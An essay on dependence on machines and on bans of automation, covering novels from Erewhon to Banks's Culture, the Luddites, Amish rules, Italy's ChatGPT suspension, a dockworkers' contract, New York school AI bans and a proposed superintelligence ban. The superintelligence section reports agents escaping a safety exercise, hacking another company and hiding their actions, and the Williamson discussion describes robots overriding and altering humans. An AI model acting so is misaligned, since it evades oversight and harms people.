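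Another Erewhonian writer replies that machines are extra limbs, which people, unlike other animals, can detach from their bodies. A spade, for example, lengthens the forearm. On this view, destroying machines is a kind of amputation. The comparison suits a spade, which does nothing until somebody picks it up, better than an engine that needs somebody to stoke it all night. The writer still worries that machines will make life so easy that the human body wastes away.

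The professor won the argument. The Erewhonians wrangled for several years about a mangle that washerwomen used, and finally agreed to destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years, a cutoff that just included the mangle. An invention's age is a poor guide to its danger, though a rule based on age is easy to enforce. A backlash followed, with years of civil war that reportedly halved the population. The opponents of machines won, using the latest weapons and inventing several new ones.

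By the time the narrator arrives, the ban works. Scholars have figured out what the old machines did, but nobody wants to use them. Butler mentions the misery that followed the change but doesn't explain how people relearned trades nearly three centuries out of date. Fritz Leiber treated that difficulty comically in *The Silver Eggheads* (1962). As The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Automation* recounts, Leiber's novelists only operate machines called Wordmills, which write their books. The novelists smash the Wordmills, then find that writing without them is harder than they had supposed.

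### What takes the banned machine's place

Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) takes place about ten thousand years after the Butlerian Jihad, a war against computers and thinking machines. Many readers take the name as a reference to Butler. A commandment still forbids anyone to make a machine in the likeness of a human mind.

Herbert's characters give a different reason for the ban than Butler's professor does. An old woman from the Bene Gesserit, an order that trains women to control their minds and bodies, explains that people once handed their thinking to machines in the hope of becoming free, but other people who had machines then enslaved them. She believes the revolt did people good by taking away a crutch and forcing them to develop their own abilities.

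Herbert's plot partly supports her claim. Specialists called Mentats do the work of computers in their heads, and navigators guide starships by glimpsing the future. People might never have developed these skills if they had had computers. But a Mentat, like a computer, can reach the wrong conclusion when given false information. Thufir Hawat, a Mentat who serves the hero's family, trusts evidence that an enemy has planted and suspects an innocent woman, while the real traitor goes undetected.

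The navigators also need a drug, the spice, which comes from a single desert planet. Nobles take it to prolong their lives, and heavy users die without it. At the end of the novel, the hero, Paul Atreides, wins the empire by threatening to destroy the spice. The navigators' guild has no other supply, so it gives in at once, and the emperor cannot hold out without the guild. The scene closely fits Emerson's theory that power comes from controlling what others cannot get elsewhere.

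A ban ends dependence on a machine, but people can come to depend just as heavily on whatever replaces it. *Dune* is a reason to ask who will do a banned machine's work and what they will need to do it. It isn't evidence that real bans end in drug monopolies, because Herbert invented the spice and made it scarce.

### Nobody left who can mend the machine

In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, where the Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation at the press of a button. Vashti gives lectures to audiences she never meets. Her son Kuno climbs to the surface to look at the hills, without permission, and the Mending Apparatus, the Machine's repair system, drags him back.

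In Forster's "The Machine Stops", people gradually lost their understanding of the Machine without anyone choosing to. Its designers left full directions, but each of their successors mastered only a portion of them. As people learned their own duties better, they understood their neighbours' duties less, until no one in the world understood the whole Machine. Forster writes that people served it with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence", though to them this would have looked like growing expertise.

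The authorities then abolish respirators, without which nobody can stay long on the surface. Few people object. A celebrated lecturer has told them to beware of first-hand ideas and to prefer tenth-hand ones. Without respirators, they lose their only fallback and their best chance of finding out whether they could live outside. When Kuno says he has seen people on the surface, Vashti is sure he is mad, partly because no lecturer has ever mentioned such people.

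The collapse starts with sighing noises in the music. Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to forward her complaint to the Central Committee but refuses to tell her whether anyone else has complained. After a while she hears the sighs as part of the tune. Others get used to mouldy artificial fruit and stinking bathwater. They lose patience only when their beds fail to appear, and the Committee then admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. The inhabitants of Sumatra are asked to study the central power station in France. Soon communications stop, then the light and air fail, and Vashti and Kuno die with everyone else in their city.

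It is hard to believe that one machine would serve the whole world without a spare. It is also odd that the machine had never failed badly enough to keep a few engineers in practice. The slow decline is much more convincing. People with nothing to compare the music to might well lower their standards, and a system that kept each complaint private would stop them from learning that the fault was widespread.

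As Vashti and Kuno die in "The Machine Stops", Forster compares civilisation to a garment that was heavenly as long as people could take it off at will, so he isn't condemning machines as such. Being able to take the garment off is close to what separates reliance from dependence.

### Protection from every risk

The machines in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) never break down. Small black robots called humanoids arrive in a town and offer their services free. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". Underhill, who sells a rival make of household robot, soon loses his business and finds that he cannot open the new doors in his house. The humanoids don't let his wife cook, because kitchens are dangerous. His daughter gives up the violin because she will never play as well as they can.

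The humanoids' inventor, Sledge, built them to end war and now regrets it. He tries to destroy the centre that controls them and fails. The humanoids operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful and full of praise for them. Underhill hastily assures them that he is happy too.

The humanoids follow their instructions faithfully, but the instructions are flawed. The directive covers even the slightest harm, and nearly everything people enjoy involves some risk. Asimov's First Law could have the same result if robots took its clause about inaction literally enough. The humanoids also treat unhappiness as a harm, so they cannot leave objectors alone. Because they operate on people who aren't content, nobody can judge the arrangement by asking people whether they are.

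Williamson soon returned to the humanoids in *The Humanoids* (1949), in which a scientist named Clay Forester fights them alongside a small band of people with psychic powers. He loses and ends up healed and grateful. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says this ending "decisively overturned the moral" of the earlier story. It groups the novel with others by writers who worked under John W. Campbell, Asimov's editor, and argued that robots would be a tremendous asset if people learned to use them responsibly. Williamson may have intended to make that argument, but Forester comes round only after the machines have altered his mind, much as Sledge was grateful after his operation.

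### Nothing useful to do

Kurt Vonnegut took the idea for *Player Piano* (1952) from something he saw while working at General Electric. Morse, in *Sensational Implications*, quotes his account of meeting an engineer there who had developed a milling machine that ran on punched cards. Milling machine operators were then among the best-paid machinists in the world, and the machine did the job as well as most of them could.

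In the novel, a giant computer, EPICAC XIV, decides how many refrigerators the United States will make and what kinds of books people should read. Managers and engineers still have careers. Most other people live in places like Homestead, across the river from Ilium's factories, with plenty of goods and little to do. Rudy Hertz was such a good machinist that engineers recorded his movements and used the recording to run the lathes without him. He is proud of this. In a bar, he puts a coin in a player piano and says you can almost see a ghost at the keys.

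A visiting ruler, the Shah of Bratpuhr, insists on calling ordinary Americans by his own people's word for slaves. He wants to ask the computer what people are for. Paul Proteus, a successful manager, has begun to wonder the same thing. He buys an old farm as an escape but finds he cannot run it.

Proteus becomes the figurehead of a revolt whose followers smash the machines in Ilium. Just after the fighting ends, a crowd gathers around a broken orange soda machine, and Bud Calhoun repairs it. Bud is a brilliant mechanic who lost his job by inventing a machine that could do it. Morse interprets the repair as the act of a slave who has confused the machine with its purpose and is about to put himself out of work again.

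Vonnegut gives some support to a kinder view of the menders. He describes one of them as proud and smiling because his hands are busy with what they like doing best. These people wanted to be useful, and they are good at building and repairing machines. A lasting ban would have to forbid the work Bud enjoys most, a difficulty Butler's professor never considers.

Vonnegut biases his story against automation by making idleness in Homestead so dreary. People there have lost their work and are also rigidly ranked by test scores, and it's hard to tell which does more damage. People with free time and equal standing might find plenty to do.

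### Machines for the irksome work

William Morris, the Victorian designer and socialist, imagined such people sixty years before Vonnegut. His *News from Nowhere* (1890) sends a narrator from Morris's own time to a future England without money or employers. An old man called Hammond explains that people there use machines for work that would be irksome to do by hand, and do without them when they enjoy the work. When a task is too unpleasant, they sometimes give it up and go without the product.

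This rule ignores whether a person or a machine does a job better. Another of Morris's characters says that by the time handicraft returned, machines could have done almost all the necessary work. He mocks the old hope that machines would do the world's daily work and leave clever people free for art and science. He thinks that only slaves and slaveholders could live solely by setting machines going.

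Morris was less hostile to machinery than his reputation suggests. According to *Mr. William Morris on Machinery*, a newspaper report of one of his lectures, he did not denounce any particular machine and accepted that machines might have a place under socialism. He complained that so-called labour-saving machines had not shortened anybody's working day, and said they ought to be called profit-grinding machines. In the novel nobody buys or sells, so a potter who works slowly for pleasure cannot lose his living to a factory. The rule would be much harder to keep in an economy where a factory could put him out of work.

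Morris also leaves out the people who look after the machines. His narrator sees barges moving along the Thames by some new kind of power and takes care not to ask how it works. Somebody must build and repair the barges, but Morris doesn't say whether that counts as pleasant work or how many people could do it.

A young woman called Ellen sees another weakness. She says people have become careless about history and leave it to old scholars like Hammond. They might one day find a change too exciting to resist because they don't recognise it as something their ancestors tried and regretted. In her view, a society that limits its machines has to keep teaching people why, or a later generation will see only the inconvenience.

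### Living well under abler minds

Iain M. Banks imagined people who depend on machines almost completely and flourish. His Culture novels, published from 1987, describe some thirty trillion people across the galaxy who live without poverty or compulsory work. Immensely intelligent machines called Minds run the starships and many of the artificial worlds. Banks concedes in *A few notes on The Culture* (1994) that the ships do not need the humans on board, whose status is "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

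Banks has an answer to Vonnegut's problem. He writes that people hate to feel exploited but also hate to feel useless, so the Culture can adjust how much supervision its factories require to suit the number of people who want to supervise. It also has an organisation called Contact, which does good works among other civilisations and lets everyone at home feel useful indirectly. A job that existed for his benefit would probably not satisfy Vonnegut's Bud Calhoun for long.

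Citizens of Iain M. Banks's Culture can vote on any issue that affects them, and anyone can propose a ballot. But a machine usually carries out the result, with humans acting as liaison officers. Banks says that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" to their guests. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* notes that citizens can tell the Minds to stop monitoring them, and the Minds appear to comply. An ordinary citizen would have no way to check. Fetlińska's *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* cites an earlier critic's view that the Minds play out the main plot of *Excession* (1996) over the humans' heads.

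People in the Culture are still much better off than those under Asimov's Machines, because they know who runs things and may leave. When the Culture voted to go to war, millions of ships and hundreds of its artificial worlds declared themselves neutral and split away. However, individuals who leave lose the Culture's technology, and Contact watches where they settle. In *Consider Phlebas* (1987), the first of the novels, Banks makes his main character, Horza, an enemy of the Culture. Horza fights for a race of religious zealots because he thinks they at least side with living things against machines.

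All this depends on the Minds' goodwill. Banks argues that real artificial intelligences might well agree to help the civilisation that made them, and that designers could perhaps make this more likely, but in the novels he simply assumes it. The Culture therefore can't help readers decide whether to trust such machines, but it can help them consider whether anything would still be wrong if the machines deserved that trust.

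### What a story can establish

A story can show how a failure might happen. If each step is believable, readers learn of a possibility they may have overlooked and can look for the same steps elsewhere. After reading Forster's account of the music, they might check whether people who use a machine every day stop noticing its small faults. Vonnegut started from a real machine and invented the society around it.

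A story can also test a value by removing the usual objections. Williamson's humanoids never malfunction and Banks's citizens want for nothing, so a reader who still recoils must be objecting to something other than breakdown or poverty. Philosophers use thought experiments in the same way, but novelists influence the result more because they choose which characters the reader follows. "With Folded Hands" might seem less horrible if its main character were an invalid who had always needed help.

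Stories can't show how likely an outcome is, no matter how many there are. Williamson gave the same robots two opposite endings within two years, though nothing about robots had changed in between. Butler expressed more than one view of machines in articles he published in the 1860s and later reworked for *Erewhon*. In a preface, he denied that the chapters on machines were meant to mock Darwin and hinted that their target was another book's "specious misuse of analogy". The professor's argument may still have some merit, but it would be a mistake to quote it as Butler's forecast.

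Fashion affects what writers predict about machines. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Machines* describes a common faith in the 1930s that inventions could solve every human problem, a peak of anxiety in the 1950s, and an uneasy reconciliation from the 1960s on. These changes show how people felt about machines better than they show how dangerous the machines were.

Plots also need trouble, which makes disaster more common in fiction than balance. In *News from Nowhere*, Clara asks why her contemporaries rarely write about or paint their own happy lives, and wishes those lives were interesting enough. Banks had the same difficulty, and set most of his Culture stories around Contact even though he called it no more typical of the Culture than an armed service is of a peaceful state. A town where the machines work, several people can mend them and nobody comes to harm would give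 a novelist very little to write about, so its absence from fiction doesn't show that it would be hard to build.

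## What happens when people ban or restrict an automated technology?

Restrictions on automated machines range from an Italian order that lasted four weeks to Amish church rules about a century old. Supporters of a ban usually start by pointing to irreversible losses. A government can lift a ban next year, but a hospital that has lost every doctor able to read a scan unaided may need a decade to train more. When people can't tell which machines will do that kind of damage, waiting lets them adopt or reject a machine later. It also gives researchers time to study the machine and schools and employers time to prepare for it.

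This reasoning is weaker when the machine would prevent permanent losses. If a program finds tumours that doctors miss, some patients will die during the ban, and lifting it later won't help them. People may also learn little during the ban unless someone is testing the machine somewhere.

Another argument for regulation is that competition can make firms rely on automation more than they want to. Suppose two delivery firms would both like drivers who can find their way without a screen. Training costs money, so if one firm drops it and cuts its prices, the other has to do the same or lose customers. Each might prefer that both keep training, but neither can afford to do it alone, so only a rule that binds them both will keep the training in place.

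Some heads of AI companies have said they would support slowing down if others did too. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were also pausing. A month later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Such promises commit them to little while nobody else shows any sign of stopping, but we would also expect to hear them from people who want to slow down and feel unable to do it alone.

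### What the Luddites demanded

The Luddites, the most famous opponents of machinery, wanted something much narrower than a ban on machines. They were textile workers in the English Midlands and North who broke machines at night between 1811 and 1816 in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. The Nottinghamshire knitters among them earned their living on the stocking frame, a machine that was already more than two hundred years old.

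The Luddites who broke knitting frames objected to how some employers used the machines. These employers used wide frames to knit cloth that they cut up and sewed into cheap stockings, which fell apart and damaged the trade's reputation. They also hired people who had not served an apprenticeship, and they paid less than the customary prices. The Luddites often spared the machines of employers who kept to the customs. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called tactics like theirs "collective bargaining by riot".

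The croppers of Yorkshire were closer to refusing machines outright. They finished woollen cloth by raising its surface and trimming it with heavy hand shears, and two machines, the gig mill and the shearing frame, threatened nearly all of that work. But E. P. Thompson records in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) that before the violence began there were proposals to introduce the machines gradually while the displaced men found other work. Another proposal was a tax of sixpence a yard on machine-dressed cloth to support men looking for jobs.

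Parliament had little interest in such bargains. In 1809 it repealed the old laws against gig mills, and in 1812 it made frame-breaking a capital crime. A bill to regulate the knitting trade passed the Commons that year but failed in the Lords. The authorities hanged seventeen men at York in January 1813. Thompson quotes figures showing that Yorkshire had 5 gig mills in 1806 and 72 in 1817, when more than a third of the county's 3,378 croppers had no work.

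The Luddites never won a lasting restriction on machines, so their case offers little evidence about how restrictions work once in force. It does show that people who break machines may have specific complaints, some of which an employer could settle without giving up the machine.

### How the Amish decide

The Amish, a Christian group of more than 400,000 people, mostly in the United States, have restricted technology for generations. Each church district, usually of 20 to 40 households, has its own largely unwritten rules, and its baptised members reaffirm them twice a year before communion. New devices often come in when one member starts using them. The neighbours watch what happens, and the church then tolerates the device, limits it or asks the member to put it away.

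The Amish care less about how well a machine works than about how it would affect family life and neighbours' need for one another. Many Amish districts removed telephones from homes in the early twentieth century and later allowed a shared telephone in a shed at the end of the lane, where people could call a doctor but were unlikely to chat all evening. Most Amish may ride in a car but may not own one, since a family with a car can easily live its life elsewhere. They commonly refuse electricity from the public grid, yet many of their workshops run powerful tools on compressed air or batteries.

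Amish restrictions on technology preserve fallbacks. A household that heats, cooks and travels without the grid will hardly notice a power cut. But the restrictions also make some dependence harder to see. A building crew that hires a neighbour's van every morning depends on cars about as much as a commuter does, and also on the neighbour being free to drive.

The Amish can enforce limits on technology most easily when other people can see the device. A car is hard to hide, and a member who refuses to give one up may face excommunication and shunning. Church leaders have had much more trouble with smartphones, which fit in a pocket. The system also relies on people having chosen it. The Amish baptise adults, so anyone who dislikes the rules can decline to join, whereas a government would have to apply the same rules to everybody.

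### Italy suspends ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy through ChatGPT (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*). Italians had lost access by 1 April. The regulator acted because it was worried about privacy and children, not to prevent dependence.

Within two weeks, the regulator set conditions for lifting its order against ChatGPT. Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*, a statement of 12 April, lists them. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, let them object to its use in training, and correct or erase false statements about them. It also had to ask users their age at once and plan a stronger age check for later in the year. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reports that the regulator lifted the order on 28 April, after OpenAI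 agreed to give users more information and rights.

The suspension was more effective at winning concessions from OpenAI than the fine that followed. In November 2024 the regulator fined the company €15 million, partly for failing to run a public information campaign that the regulator had ordered. A Rome court annulled the decision in March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction, not on whether OpenAI had broken the rules. It held that the case belonged to the Irish regulator once OpenAI had its European base in Ireland.

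The suspension also gave economists a natural experiment. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared the Monday to Thursday before the ban with the Monday to Thursday after it, then subtracted the change in the other three countries from the change in Italy to cancel out anything that affected all four equally, such as the approach of Easter.

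On an average day, about 23% of these users did something productive on the site, such as submitting code. The ban did not clearly change that figure for Italians as a whole, but they became less likely to close an issue (a reported bug or request). Their daily chance of doing so fell by about 0.45 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.4%.

Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. In the first two working days, they were about 10% more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The gain then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT's wrong answers had been slowing beginners down, but concede that the tool may instead have distracted them. The researchers had to judge experience by the age of a person's GitHub account, so a veteran who joined in 2018 would count as a beginner.

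Kreitmeir and Raschky's first study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (April 2023), contradicts their 2024 paper. It reported that Italian output fell by around 50% for two working days and then recovered. The study covered about 8,000 users and measured output by releases, which are finished versions of software that others can download. Releases are rare, the fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of activity in the same study showed no clear drop. The 2024 paper replaces it, so the 50% figure is best disregarded. The reversal is a good reason for caution about any single estimate of a ban's effect.

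Both papers report the same evidence that people evaded the ban. Many Italians searched for a virtual private network, or VPN, which makes a computer appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate that on the first working day of the ban, Google's index of searches about VPNs in Italy was 52 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than it would have been without the ban. Over the week the average difference was 21 points. Use of unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that hides where its users are, rose by 9 to 10%. Some people who searched for a VPN may not have used one, and many employers forbid VPNs on office computers, so nobody knows how many people got round the ban.

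None of this measures dependence very well. ChatGPT was four months old, so few programmers had had time to lose skills by relying on it, and Kreitmeir and Raschky note that GitHub's own coding assistant, Copilot, and the rival chatbots Claude and Bard stayed available. Losing one of several tools for four days that early did little harm, but a similar ban on all such tools today might do much more.

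### A contract against driverless docks

Dockworkers on the east and Gulf coasts of the United States have won a six-year restriction on automation. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), struck for three days in October 2024 and reached a deal on automation the following January. ILA's *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen's Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports* (2025) reports that nearly 99% of votes favoured the deal.

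The *Master Contract* signed by USMX, an employers' alliance, runs until 30 September 2030. It forbids fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". It also forbids remote operation of the big cranes that lift containers on and off ships.

Other new technology is open to negotiation. An employer must notify the union before buying it and describe its effect on safety, output and staffing. Local talks can then last up to 120 days. If they fail, the dispute goes to a joint committee and then to an arbitrator, whose decision binds both sides. The union can therefore delay a machine and bargain over who will work with it, but it has no final veto.

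The compromise on cranes that stack containers on land lets employers add more of them and run them remotely, as long as a union member controls how the cargo moves. Each new crane needs at least one operator whenever the terminal is serving trucks and a ship at the same time. Employers at the semi-automated terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, had been able to assign several cranes to one worker watching by video, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*.

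That is less than the union had asked for. The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6 Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology* reports that the union had said it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation. Labor Notes expected semi-automated cranes to keep spreading and mentioned a plan to add 36 to the 116 already working in the Port of Virginia.

A terminal that breaks the rules owes $10,000 a day to a local fund that pays benefits to dockworkers. At $54 an hour, the top basic wage since October 2026, that would pay about 23 people for an eight-hour day. A terminal that could replace many more than 23 workers might find the penalty cheaper than their wages. The union's stronger sanction is to withhold its labour, which it may do if an operator breaks the rules and refuses to admit it. Breaches are also hard to hide, because union members can see when a crane has nobody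 at the controls.

The contract covers every major container port from Maine to Texas, so no port on those coasts can undercut another by automating. On the west coast, however, the employers' *Technology Automation Fact Sheet* (PMA, 2025) quotes a contract that bars the union from interfering with labour-saving devices, and in Long Beach driverless trucks and cranes have replaced human operators. Some cargo could shift to cheaper western ports, but a container bound for New Jersey would then have to cross the continent by land, which gives the eastern ports some protection from this competition.

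The dockworkers have kept people at the controls, but those people still rely on technical aids. According to an appendix to the contract, human operators can stack containers two inches apart with the help of cameras, position sensors and systems that stop the load from swaying. An operator who has only worked with those aids may be unable to stack containers that closely when the aids fail. Keeping people at the controls protects jobs well, but it would protect the underlying skill only if the terminals also trained people to work without the aids.

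The union has also taken a share of the gains from machines it could not stop. Since 1960, shipping companies have paid a "container royalty" on each ton of certain cargo, which now supplements dockworkers' wages. The royalty is much like the sixpence a yard that Yorkshire's croppers sought but did not get.

### Two bans in New York's schools

New York City has banned chatbots in its schools twice. The first ban came in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, when officials blocked it on school devices and networks. Pupils could still use it on their own phones or at home, so the ban mattered most to those who had neither a phone nor a computer. In May the schools chancellor, David Banks, lifted the ban, which he blamed on "knee-jerk fear."

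The second attempt, in September 2026, is wider in some ways and more careful in others. News 12's *New York City schools ban student use of generative AI* (2026) describes a one-year moratorium on students' use of generative AI through eighth grade (about age 14). Gould (2026), in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*, reports that it covers about 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's pupils. High schools may make limited use of the technology, for example to teach pupils about AI. Assistive technology is still allowed for disabled pupils and those learning English. Teachers may not use AI for grading.

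Los Angeles went further and announced a moratorium for students of all ages, as Education Week reported that month in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*

The 2023 rule tried to keep children away from one website, which a school can't do once they go home. The new rule mostly governs lessons, so the people who have to comply are teachers employed by the city. It also applies to generative AI in general, so a class can't switch to a rival chatbot. It still can't control how children do their homework, and a child who secretly uses a chatbot at home may get less help using it well, because no teacher will have discussed it with her.

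Nobody yet has the evidence to say whether the ban will help children learn. A Stanford review of 1,686 papers found only 52 that could test cause and effect, Education Week reported in November 2026 in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple*. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

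That result suggests a narrower rule than New York's, one that lets children use chatbots for explanations but not to write their essays. Such a rule would be harder to enforce because the same chatbot can do both. Because so little is known, a pause that expires after a year is easier to defend than a permanent ban. But researchers will learn little from the pause unless they compare the children it covers with similar children elsewhere.

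### When restrictions hold

These few cases are not a random sample, but they differ in ways that probably matter. The dockworkers' rule is narrow and concerns machines the size of buildings. Italy's order concerned a website that anyone could reach by changing a setting, and the Amish, who are very good at keeping rules, struggle to restrict telephones small enough to hide.

Substitutes make a restriction easier to live with. A terminal without driverless cranes can still move containers with crane operators, and a seventh-grade class can use the methods its teacher used in 2021. Both will become harder to arrange as those operators and teachers retire. A ban is much harder to live with once the machine has displaced its alternatives. This is the one point on which the professor in Butler's *Erewhon* was plainly right. But a substitute that is too similar defeats the purpose of the restriction.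 An Italian who switched from ChatGPT to another chatbot obeyed the order but relied on AI as much as before.

People who follow a restriction face steady pressure from competitors who are not bound by it. A Nottingham hosier who stopped making cheap stockings had to compete with others who still made them. The eastern docks have removed most of that pressure by applying the same rule to every port at once, and the Amish reduce it by buying from and helping one another.

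Rules also seem to work better when the people they restrict have agreed to them. Dockworkers voted for theirs and Amish adults promise to keep theirs, so both groups have thousands of members who will notice a breach and object. Italian programmers had about a day's notice of a decision that nobody had asked them about, and many looked for a way around it. A government can make up for missing consent with inspections and penalties, but these cost more the more people it has to watch.

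### A proposal to ban superintelligence

The largest ban now under discussion is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026. They unveiled the bill itself on 23 September. It would apply to machines that do not exist yet, though on some readings it would cover existing ones.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as any AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government. The bill would ban developing or deploying such systems. Work on other advanced AI would stop until a new federal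 department had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* presents the bill mainly as a way to stop companies from building machines that humans cannot control. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the sponsors cited a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own, escaped from a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents also tried to hide what they were doing.

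Some people inside the industry agree with them. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely result of the present course. If they are right about the stakes, irreversible loss is a stronger reason to ban superintelligence than to ban any other machine, because nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

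Critics first object to the definition, as *Reason* magazine did in the title of a November 2026 article, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* The objection has some merit because current models already outperform most people at a wide range of mental work, and a prosecutor could argue that they match human performance "across a broad range" of tasks. A ban that covered these models would take away tools that people use every day, and people would be far more tempted to evade it than in Italy. The sponsors could answer much of this objection by relying on the second definition, but officials would then need a reliable test of whether a system could disempower humanity.

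Some people who want AI to slow down also think the bill goes too far. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei asks for legislation to delay and inspect the most powerful models, but he opposes a general pause.

Enforcement would be easier than it was for ChatGPT in one respect, because training the most advanced models takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. A model's abilities are much harder to detect, and its makers may discover them only after building it. The bill partly allows for this, since the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any existing superintelligence. However, copies of a model might survive after the original is destroyed.

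The bill's greatest difficulty is the number of foreign rivals that could carry on. American law can bind American companies, which would free them from competing with one another, but it can't bind a laboratory abroad in the same way. Sanders and Casar would therefore make it US policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls to stop others from building superintelligence. No one knows whether that would work. Supporters can fairly reply that even an imperfect ban might delay the most dangerous systems by some years, and that the delay would be worthwhile if researchers used it to learn how to control them.

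Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, and Cappelletti thought from the start that it was unlikely to pass. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless its sponsors reintroduce it. Casar already seems to be seeking a narrower ban. According to *Reason*, he said in November that his priority for the next Congress was to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Sanders still wants both a pause and a ban, and he called for them again in the Senate, according to *Newsweek*'s December article *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*.

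## Do people lose skills when machines do their work, and does it matter?

People may do badly without a machine because they have lost a skill, because they never learned it, or because they are used to working with the machine. Arguments for banning or delaying a machine often assume the first, and that the lost skill can't easily be regained. A pilot who has followed a computer for years may forget how to navigate by radio beacon. A student who has had a chatbot since her first programming lesson never learned to find her own mistakes. Medical educators call this never-skilling, according to *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026). Someone who still has the skill but has arranged her habits around the tool may have a bad afternoon when it disappears and be back to normal the following week.

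Someone who performs worse without a machine may have forgotten a skill, never learned it, or suffered only a temporary dip, and it matters which. People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, so a pilot who has forgotten something needs less help than a student who never knew it. A temporary dip does harm only if the machine fails at a bad moment. To tell the three apart, researchers would have to test people again after they had worked unaided for a while, and very few have done so.

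### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why automating a job can make the work left to people harder. She was writing mainly about industrial process plants, where a few operators in a control room look after machinery that runs mostly on its own.

She argues that designers think of operators as unreliable and therefore automate every task they can. The operators keep the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate, including taking over when something goes wrong.

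Operators need practice to take over from a machine, and they no longer get it when the machine does the work. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new target level smoothly, with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots the target in one direction and then the other. Physical skills fade without use, particularly the sense of when to act and how strongly, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may now control the plant like a beginner. Knowledge of the plant fades as well, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge doubted that classes could replace practice, since people come to understand a plant by operating it and seeing the results.

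An emergency at an industrial plant demands more skill than ordinary work, because the plant is behaving strangely. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from a failed machine has to act without that preparation.

Meanwhile, the operators are supposed to watch the machine for faults. Bainbridge thought this was close to impossible, partly because people can't pay close attention to an uneventful display for long, and partly because operators can't easily check a machine that was installed to make better decisions than they could.

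She concluded that future operators would lack the experience that the operators of her day had gained by running plants manually. She also concluded that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would hardly ever get to practise on a real fault.

Bainbridge's paper relies on argument and cites few measurements of operators losing skills. Its argument also depends on somebody having to take over from the machine. She recommended automatic shutdown for plants that can shut down simply and cheaply. Operators' rusty skills matter much less there than in an aircraft over the ocean, where shutting down is not an option.

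### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. In July 2012 the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, published its final report, which reconstructs the last minutes from the flight recorders. Ice crystals had probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed.

- About 02:02: The captain leaves the cockpit to rest, and two copilots stay at the controls.
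- 02:10:05: The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust. The copilot on the right takes over and raises the nose. The speed on the left-hand display falls from about 275 knots to 60.
- 02:10:16: The other copilot says, "we've lost the speeds". He soon notices that they are climbing and asks his colleague several times to descend.
- 02:10:36: The left-hand display shows the correct speed again.
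- 02:10:51: The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds. The copilot who is flying selects full thrust and keeps raising the nose. The aircraft reaches about 38,000 feet.
- 02:11:42: The captain returns. The aircraft is at about 35,000 feet and falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.
- 02:14:28: The recordings end.

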